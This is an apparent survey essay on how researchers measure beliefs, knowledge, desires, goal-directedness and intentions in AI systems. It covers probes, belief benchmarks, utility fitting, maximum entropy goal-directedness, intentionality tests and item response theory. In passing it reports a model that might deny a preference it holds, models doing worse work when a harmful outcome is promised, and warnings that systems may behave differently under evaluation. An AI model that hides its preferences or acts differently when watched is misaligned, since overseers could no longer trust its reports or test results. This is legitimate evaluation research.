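| **Correctly ranked pairs** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

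Gemma's knowledge score for this fact is 0.375, 0.625 or 1, depending on the column. Calibration has the same problem, since Gemma's confidence in "BMW" could be 0.761, 0.941 or 0.024.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and three models, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's score for knowledge was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' outputs (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

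These results show that the models contain information that a trained classifier can use, but not that the models use it themselves. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, a state that makes no difference to the output is a poor candidate for a belief. If we scored Gemma's beliefs from its answers and its knowledge from the probe, we would conclude that it knows who makes the bus but doesn't believe it. Radford might accept that, as he did for his quiz contestant, but here it would result only from measuring belief and knowledge differently. A profile should measure both in the same way, so that an agent can't be scored as knowing something it doesn't believe.

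The ranking score also omits part of what we normally mean by knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing Paris is the capital of France may require knowing related facts, such as that Paris is in France. Their definition averages over different wordings of a question, but they tested only one wording of each question to save computation.

### Chalmers's thought log

Probes test propositions that an investigator has chosen in advance. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. He imagines a "thought logging" system that would turn a full description of an AI system's computations into a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move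 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

We could build an attitude profile from such a log by checking which judgments were true, how long they lasted, and how many led to actions. The entries would also resemble the formulas that Λ requires as input, so a reliable log would weaken Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's reason for giving neural networks a score of zero.

Chalmers says that no current method can produce a log of an AI system's attitudes. A system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so a complete log would never end. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or only the most important ones.

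Each existing method has further problems. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can change its travel advice to match, yet may not mention the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. Probes need examples whose truth the investigator already knows, which are easy to get for a board game but harder to get for the real world. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of simpler features, can find concepts without a list prepared in advance. But finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" doesn't reveal whether the proposition is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether the system wants it, believes it or is only supposing it. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, but it is often an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

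On many philosophical theories, what a state represents depends partly on its causes outside the system, so a log based only on internal computations could misidentify a belief. Chalmers thinks investigators could add information about the environment or describe beliefs more narrowly, for example as being about "the clear liquid around here" instead of water. He also notes that a model may answer a question differently when it is reworded. The model may then have no settled belief to log, as Schwitzgebel says of some people.

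### Beliefs about the user's beliefs

A log would also have to record what a system believes separately from what it thinks the user believes. Many tests with "belief" in their names measure only the system's ability to track the user's beliefs.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, one of the best-known benchmarks for belief and knowledge in language models. In one task, a user says he believes a claim, then asks the model whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. On this task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true claims to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In the 2024 results, models did better on other people's beliefs (80.7%)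 than on the user's (54.4%). They also lacked a firm grasp of the principle that only truths can be known.

A model that rejects the user's claim is, if anything, letting its own view of the facts interfere with its answer, so these failures don't show that the models lack beliefs. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gives evidence for this explanation from ten openly available models, which were asked the KaBLE question in 18 wordings. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims, as we would expect if the models were checking the claim and agreeing with users who doubted falsehoods.

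When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims introduced by phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Accuracy fell to 37.2% when they told the models to check. So the models could often do the task but were instead answering whether the claim was true. In one model, reducing attention to the claim raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at identifying false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The same change had little effect in most of the other models.

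*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can act on what a user believes. In one example, a user sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing, and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment. A good assistant should recognise the mistake and switch environments. Across 390 such cases, most models proposed better solutions when told to work out the user's beliefs first, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13 points on average. Models may therefore be able to infer users' beliefs but not do so unless prompted.

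Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, score a simulated user's belief, desire, intention and emotion at each turn of a conversation to judge how the agent affects that user. The scores therefore don't profile the agent's own attitudes. An agent asking for a charitable donation, for example, could do well by convincing the user that the money will help, whether or not the agent believes it.

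Skill at tracking or changing a user's beliefs belongs in an ability profile. An agent that works out what a user believes has a belief about a belief, which would count towards its nesting depth. But the error-message example requires separate records for the agent's belief that the package is installed and its belief that the user thinks it is missing.

### What the entries should contain

Suppose we test a baking assistant on 200 factual claims, using a method that we have already checked against Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Its entries might look like this, with invented numbers:

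| Part of the entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Has a belief about 160 of the 200 claims |
| Accuracy | 128 of the 160 beliefs are true |
| Confidence | Average Brier penalty of 0.15; claims held at 90% are true 82% of the time |
| Coherence | Probabilities for a claim and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.05 on average |
| Stability | Keeps 115 of 128 true beliefs against bad arguments; drops 12 of 32 false ones when given good evidence |
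| Use | Acts on 130 of the 160 beliefs when writing recipes |
| Knowledge | 96 of the 160 beliefs are true, stable and used |

Coverage matters because an agent could score high on accuracy by having beliefs only about easy questions. The tester can also distort the results by discarding answers. Slocum and colleagues left out answers that their judge, another language model, classified as ambiguous, so their percentages describe only the clear answers. The entry should therefore report how many answers the tester discarded, the list of claims, the method of measurement, and the model and prompt, since changing the model or prompt might change the scores.

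The assistant scores 96 out of 160, or 0.6, for knowledge. Because of cases like Williamson's burglar, we don't count a true belief that the assistant would drop at the first bad argument. We also count only beliefs that the assistant uses, so information that only a probe can access doesn't qualify.

Even so, a true, stable and useful belief might not be knowledge. Someone could pick a claim about baking at random, generate 40,000 documents supporting it, and train the assistant on them. If the claim happened to be true, the assistant could pass every test in the table, but it would be right by luck, like a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. To rule out luck, we would need to know where the training data came from and whether those sources were reliable. Herrmann and Levinstein don't make reasonableness a standard for belief, partly because it is much harder to test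 than truth. Without evidence about the sources, "stable true belief" would be a more accurate label for the last row than "knowledge".

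## How can desire and intention be scored in AI systems?

We can check the accuracy of a model's beliefs by comparing them with the facts. There are no facts for a desire to match, so investigators look at whether a model's choices are consistent with one another and whether some goal predicts what it does. Intention needs further tests, because an agent can want something without ever deciding to pursue it.

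### Fitting a utility function to choices

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated one for each of 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, showed each model two at a time, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, since the order of the options can affect the answer.

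A model may answer differently when someone repeats a question, so the method treats each outcome's utility as variable. Outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a spread $s_x$, and the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is:

$$P(\text{chooses } x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while a horse has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the kayak about 73% of the time.

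To fit the function, a program adjusts the averages and spreads until these percentages match the model's answers as closely as possible. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on those whose utilities seemed close and on outcomes they had rarely compared. They then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted answers they hadn't used in the fitting.

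Larger models were more consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

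Some of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices were disturbing. They estimated that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked.

Consistency rules out random answers, but it doesn't establish desire. A program that always picks the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly, but it wouldn't want anything. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a system must order seven versions of an outcome by how much they contain of whatever makes it worth choosing. The alphabetical program should do no better than chance.

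The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every average, or doubling all the averages and spreads, would leave the predictions unchanged. A fitted utility function therefore gives the order and relative sizes of a model's preferences, but not whether any of them is strong.

### One ranking or several?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found persists through translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing, but argues that a model's preferences change with its deployment context. A desire score would then describe a model in a particular setting, such as customer service, and might not apply to the same model elsewhere.

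A model may have several rankings even in one setting. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's repeated choices can mix different rankings of the same outcomes. For example, a model might rank policies by cost in some answers and by fairness in others. The method used by Mazeika and colleagues would treat the disagreement as random variation and produce a compromise ranking that matches neither.

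Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when they asked models to judge what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay £50 for one jacket and £30 for another, she should pay £20 to exchange the cheaper one for the more expensive one. No single utility function adequately summarised the models' judgments. This result concerns the models' ability to judge someone else's desires and doesn't show how consistent the models' own preferences are.

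### Do the preferences motivate anything?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Some outcomes concerned policies, and others concerned saving the lives of people of different religions or nationalities, or of animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the answers kept back for testing, so the main finding about consistency held up.

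Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version of the task, this was an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, it was one the model had ranked low. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which piece of work was better. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference.

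| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a preferred outcome did not reliably change any model's results on any task. A plea for effort improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices aren't evidence that the preferences work as incentives.

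The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. A model that wanted the outcome but thought the offer was fictional would have no reason to try harder, so choices alone can't separate desire from belief. The effect of harmful outcomes is some evidence against this explanation, because it shows that the models didn't ignore the sponsor's plans. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models might have responded to the harmful wording without believing any of it.

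Zhou and Ackerman also discuss a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So fitted utilities may predict what a model recommends without predicting how well it performs tasks. A desire entry in a profile should therefore report separately whether preferences are consistent and whether they guide behavior, as a belief entry does for beliefs.

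### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A utility function fitted to questionnaire answers doesn't show whether a system pursues the outcomes it prefers. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use behaviour to measure this. Following Dennett, they count a system as pursuing a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses.

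To make the predictions, we first choose a candidate goal and express it as a utility function $U$. An agent with that goal might be good or bad at achieving it, so we consider every average level of utility it could reach. For each level, we find the most random behaviour that reaches it, in order to assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its degree of success. This gives a set of predicted policies, where a policy specifies the probability of each action in each situation. The score for the agent's actual policy $\pi$ comes from the predicted policy $\hat\pi$ that fits it best:

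$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \text{situation})-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum is over each decision $D$, which has $n_D$ options. The first logarithm is higher when the goal-based prediction gave more probability to what the agent did. The second is the score of a random guess.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each predicted policy here moves towards the cheese with some probability $q$, so its average logarithm is:

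$$0.8\ln q+0.2\ln(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q=0.8$, where it equals −0.50. A random guess scores $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

We can score other mice in the same way, and also score each one for a different goal, ending up on the left:

| Mouse | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: end up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
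| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Moves away from it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 |

Each mouse has a separate score for each candidate goal, so even this one component of a profile is a list. The mouse that avoids cheese scores the same as the one that usually seeks it, because both are equally far from random. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a negative score for the avoider could distinguish the two.

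The highest possible score rises with the number of options. It is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four, so an agent can score higher simply because it had more to choose from.

When we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in a set and take the highest result. If we suspect only that the mouse's goal involves cheese, we consider the cases where it likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. The 80% mouse still scores 0.19. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve the predictions. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower limit on the true score.

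They tested both versions in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the target area, MEG for the original goal of reaching any part of it also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The score for an unknown goal stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the goal it had been given.

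MEG depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. We also need to be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

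### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time may want it as much as one that always gets it, but have a poor sense of smell. To separate desire from ability in language models, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its abilities should allow. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe the method as first estimating a model's capabilities in controlled settings, then working out the best it could do with them.

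Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. Separate tests of measuring and stacking suggest that it should manage 50 centimetres, while random building would reach 20. If it builds a 41-centimetre tower, it has gained 21 of the 30 centimetres available above chance, and we could score its goal-directedness as 0.7. A weaker model that could manage only 35 centimetres would score 1 if it built a tower of that height.

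Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most didn't make full use of their abilities. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. The shortfall might not be a lack of effort, though, because combining several steps is an ability that tests of the separate steps can miss. The evaluation also measures how well a model pursues a goal that someone else assigned, so a model with a strong desire for something else could get a low score.

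### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the result depends on how we describe the goal. A mouse running towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. It might want cheese today but not tomorrow, and we could keep adding such conditions indefinitely.

An experimenter can rule out many of these descriptions by changing the situation. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse loses interest, "food" will predict its behaviour less well than "cheese" and have a lower MEG score. But there will always be some descriptions that make the same predictions in every situation tested so far. This is more worrying when the system later enters a new situation, where MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can change.

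Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants to get there. MEG is 0 for that goal, which is reasonable if MEG measures evidence. It would be a poor measure of desire, since a prisoner can want to leave a locked cell. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG measures evidence, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

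MEG is harder to apply when two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the causal diagrams behind MEG are designed for a single agent. Game theory has methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. An investigator could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, like the wind in the cliff simulation. This works if the second mouse has fixed habits, but not if it learns to anticipate the first.

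They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem, because different machinery can produce the same goal. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This doesn't show that goals are unreadable in general, though. Mazeika and colleagues used activations from one model at a time, and their probes predicted the choices of larger models almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

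Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. A defender of MEG could agree and compare MEG to speed, which depends on a frame of reference but is the same for everyone who uses that frame. Two investigators who agree on the candidate goal, the available actions and the surroundings should likewise get the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if investigators state their assumptions.

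### What intention adds

Suppose two travel assistants have the same preferences and have each just chosen a Tuesday flight to Cairo. As long as nothing changes, they behave alike, and neither a fitted utility function nor MEG can tell us whether either has settled on the plan. To test for the commitment that Bratman describes, we could change something after the choice and see how each assistant responds. Here are some invented results from 100 trials of each change:

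| Change | Response | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Monday flight appears that is £2 cheaper | Keeps the Tuesday plan | 94 | 8 |
| The booking site crashes | Tries another way to book the Tuesday flight | 90 | 35 |
| The user asks for a hotel | Considers only stays that start on Tuesday | 97 | 52 |
| The airline cancels the flight | Drops the plan | 99 | 100 |

Assistant A behaves as though it intends to take the Tuesday flight, while B makes a new choice each time. The last row is needed because an assistant that never dropped a plan would score perfectly on the other three.

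### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader test based on how courts and philosophers infer intent from conduct. It measures only behaviour, so an outside evaluator doesn't need access to the system's weights. The evaluator sets planning problems, tasks that require tools, and tasks with interruptions, then gives the system from 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

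| Dimension | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps a goal within one context | Pursues goals reliably across contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Identifies direct results of actions | Reliably compares many possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Starts simple subtasks | Directs itself across contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks at once | Completes tasks of medium length | Persists despite deliberate interference |
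| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Mostly coherent, with lapses | Consistent across contexts |

The average of the five scores determines an Intentionality Level. Averages below 1 are level 0, levels 1, 2 and 3 start at averages of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want oversight to increase with the level, for example by requiring human approval for important actions or restricting access to tools. They suggest that developers keep systems at a level that suits the setting, such as 1 or 2, by limiting memory, planning or self-initiated action.

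Their example is a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts and revises them without being asked. They score it at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve important clauses.

The test covers more than intention. Foresight is an ability, and purpose is closer to desire. Volition isn't necessary for intention, since a builder who does only what the architect asks still intends to build the wall. Temporal commitment is the closest match, but it overlaps with purpose, which also gives points for keeping a goal despite distractions. Persistence therefore counts roughly twice in the average.

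The average can also hide differences that matter for oversight. Suppose one system scores 2 for purpose, 0 for foresight, 4 for volition, 4 for commitment and 2 for coherence, while another scores 2, 4, 1, 1 and 4 on the same dimensions. Both average 2.4, which puts them at level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari would restrict the first system's self-initiated actions, because it persists without anticipating the results, and monitor the second for strategic manipulation. An evaluator needs the five subscores to choose between the two responses.

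Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet tried the test on real systems. They say it would need revision if independent evaluators couldn't reproduce one another's scores, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

The company Norm Ai has scored real models with a different measure, in which experts rate legally relevant behaviour such as autonomy and goal persistence. In *AI agents are becoming "intentional" from a legal perspective*, the average score rises from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Haiku was the smallest model in its family and Opus belongs to Anthropic's line of larger models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of release date. The score also combines autonomy with persistence, so the rise isn't specifically evidence of stronger intentions.

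### Three dimensions for regulators

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency inside the model, along three dimensions intended to be independent of intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistent an agent's preferences are across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail. Preference rigidity is a facet of desire, goal persistence is close to intention, and independent operation resembles the autonomy in Dung's wider profile of agency.

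One proposal is to train a probe for each dimension on examples of agents doing long tasks. A second set of probes would provide directions for shifting the activations, so an operator could turn persistence up or down with a slider. Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems that score above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

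Boddy and Joseph report no experiments. Their proposal builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. That work does not show whether a model has a similar direction for its own persistence. An investigator could test this by moving the slider and repeating the Cairo trials. If the slider controlled commitment, the assistant should become more willing to switch to the Monday flight without becoming worse at finding flights.

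Persistence may be hard to separate from intelligence. Boddy and Joseph define it partly as adapting strategies after failure, which requires thinking of another one. When the booking site crashes, an assistant might give up because it isn't committed to the flight or because it can't think of another way to book. A persistence score would need a correction for ability like the one Everitt and colleagues use, such as first checking that the assistant can book by telephone when told to.

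## How are profiles estimated from test results, and do they predict better than a total?

Most realistic tasks, such as booking a flight when the site has crashed, draw on several components but produce only one result, success or failure. Researchers have worked out how to estimate separate scores from such results mainly for abilities, so most of the evidence concerns ability profiles. The same statistics could work for attitudes if someone wrote suitable test items.

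### One ability and one difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for human tests. An item is a single question or task. In the basic version, each test-taker has one ability, $\theta$, and each item has one difficulty, $b$, on the same scale. A logistic curve turns the difference between them into a probability of success:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

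The number $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $a$ is 1, an agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher, and 27% when it is one point lower. Some versions add a minimum chance of success for items that people can guess.

Psychologists usually don't know test-takers' abilities or the items' difficulties in advance, so they give the same items to many people and look for the values that make the whole pattern of results most likely. Each test-taker still gets only one number, but it improves on a percentage of correct answers, because 60% on a hard test can indicate more ability than 80% on an easy one.

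The method's estimates also depend on who takes the test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that human populations are fairly stable, whereas each new generation of AI models could change all the estimates. Standard item response theory also can't predict success on an item that nobody has tried. Researchers can avoid both problems by describing what each item requires before they look at the results.

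### When strengths make up for weaknesses

Multidimensional item response theory describes each agent by several abilities and each item by several demands. We can subtract each demand from the matching ability to get a margin, which is positive when the ability exceeds the demand. We then need a rule for combining the margins.

Under a compensatory rule, a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person, which we can do by face or by voice. Under a limiting rule, the agent needs every ability, so its weakest one limits its performance. A delivery robot that has to spot a parcel and drive to it will fail if it can't drive, however well it sees.

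Suppose the parcel task has a demand of 2 for vision and 2 for driving. Robot A scores 5 for vision and 1 for driving, so its margins are 3 and −1. Robot B scores 3 for both, so its margins are 1 and 1. Here are their chances of success under three rules:

| Rule | Formula | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory: average the margins | $\sigma\big((m_1+m_2)/2\big)$ | 73% | 73% |
| Limiting: multiply the chances | $\sigma(m_1)\,\sigma(m_2)$ | 26% | 53% |
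| Limiting: use the lowest margin | $\sigma\big(\min(m_1,m_2)\big)$ | 27% | 73% |

Both robots have a total of 6. If every item drew equally on both abilities and the compensatory rule were true, we could predict their results from the total alone. Under either limiting rule, their results would differ greatly despite the equal totals. Even under the compensatory rule, on an item that required only driving, at level 2, Robot A would succeed 27% of the time and Robot B 73%.

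A tester who assumes the wrong rule will also get the wrong profile. If the lowest margin decides the outcome, Robot A succeeds on the parcel task 27% of the time. A tester who believed that abilities compensate for one another would infer an average margin of −1, and therefore a total of 2 instead of 6.

### Measurement layouts

Suppose a simulated animal has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. It needs object permanence (the understanding that a hidden thing still exists), memory of which wall is the right one, and the ability to find a way there. If it fails, we can't tell from that task alone which of these it lacks. But if it does well on other tasks with difficult routes and on tasks that strain its memory, the most likely cause is a lack of object permanence.

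Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They draw a diagram, called a measurement layout, that connects the features of each task to the abilities, biases and random noise that could affect the result, with a formula for each connection. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's abilities from its results, starting with a wide range of possible values for each ability and giving more weight to those that would have made the agent's successes and failures likely. To predict how the agent will do on a new task, they put these estimates into the formulas. They estimate each agent's profile from its own results alone, so adding other agents to the study doesn't change it.

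The first test of this method used 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs look for rewards in a simulated arena. Each of 69 simple tasks was described by the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind. The layout contained two abilities, navigation (from 0 to 5.3) and vision (from 0 to 1.9), plus a bias to one side and a noise level. It used a limiting rule, which multiplied the chance of seeing the reward by the chance of reaching it.

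The two abilities tended to rise together. The best entrant, which succeeded on 99% of the tasks, was high on both, and the worst, which succeeded on 4%, was low on both. Entrants in the middle differed more. Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of the tasks and did worse as rewards became smaller or more distant, so the layout gave it moderate scores of 2.50 for navigation and 0.92 for vision. Sparklemotion succeeded on 36%, but its results didn't follow the difficulty of the tasks, and it scored only 0.40 for navigation and 0.59 for vision, with more noise. Two others had strong biases in opposite directions, which couldn't be seen from their totals.

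These profiles are rough, though, because 69 results are too few to estimate four numbers precisely. The standard deviation of Juohmaru's navigation score is 1.08, a fifth of the scale, so some of the differences between middling entrants could be due to chance.

Burden and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the tasks to test the layout's predictions. They compared these with using the agent's overall success rate as the forecast for every task. The layout predicted better, as measured by Brier score, for agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks. Outside that range, the overall rate leaves little room for improvement, since an agent that passes 99% of tasks will probably pass the next one.

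Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues also ran a test with invented agents. One team designed 30 agents and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tasks. A second team, which hadn't seen the designs, built a layout with seven abilities and inferred the agents' profiles. It described about three-quarters of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that had object permanence but one weakness elsewhere. The typical error for object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the layout. The layout also predicted success on new tasks more accurately than the agents' overall success rates did.

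Some of the errors came from things the second team had left out. One agent had robust object permanence only when the reward was under a cup. The layout did not include task type, and the cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The layout also failed to detect "fraudsters", such as agents that went to where they had last seen the reward.

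### The General Scales method

A measurement layout requires an expert to describe the tasks. Zhou and colleagues had a language model do this instead, following 18 written rubrics. Each rubric describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with examples. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. For instance, the Sally-Anne false-belief test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

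About a tenth as many people should be able to meet each level as the one below it, an idea that *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) develops further. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed well with those that five of the researchers settled on after discussion.

Zhou and colleagues score each of a model's abilities using only the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and the score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 items. Adding hundreds of hard questions would lower the model's accuracy but hardly change this score. However, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores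 depend on which demands tend to occur together in the items.

Among the 15 models profiled, larger ones scored higher on knowledge, while those trained to reason step by step did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds (though only about 300 items tested the last). This may explain how a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters matched the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, scoring 70% accuracy to Llama's 68%.

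To predict results, they trained a separate program for each model that took an item's 19 ratings and estimated the probability that the model would succeed. They compared this program with one that used word embeddings (numbers representing the words in the question), a small language model they trained to predict success from the full text, and the tested model's average accuracy. The table gives the chance that each method assigned a higher probability to a random item the tested model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

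| Basis for the prediction | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar benchmarks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, though they took four seconds to train on a laptop, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the ratings did clearly better. Their probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the language model.

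### Is the profile responsible for the better predictions?

Average accuracy was bound to score 0.5 because it gives every item the same probability, so any method that can tell easy items from hard ones will beat it. Zhou and colleagues' main predictor learns directly from the ratings of the items and the model's results on them, without using the model's ability profile. They say that comparing a profile with an item's demands can also predict success, but they recommend the trained predictor.

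A fairer test of the total would give each model one ability and each item one difficulty calculated from the same ratings. Psychologists have had a method for this, the linear logistic test model, since 1973, but Zhou and colleagues don't include it among their baselines.

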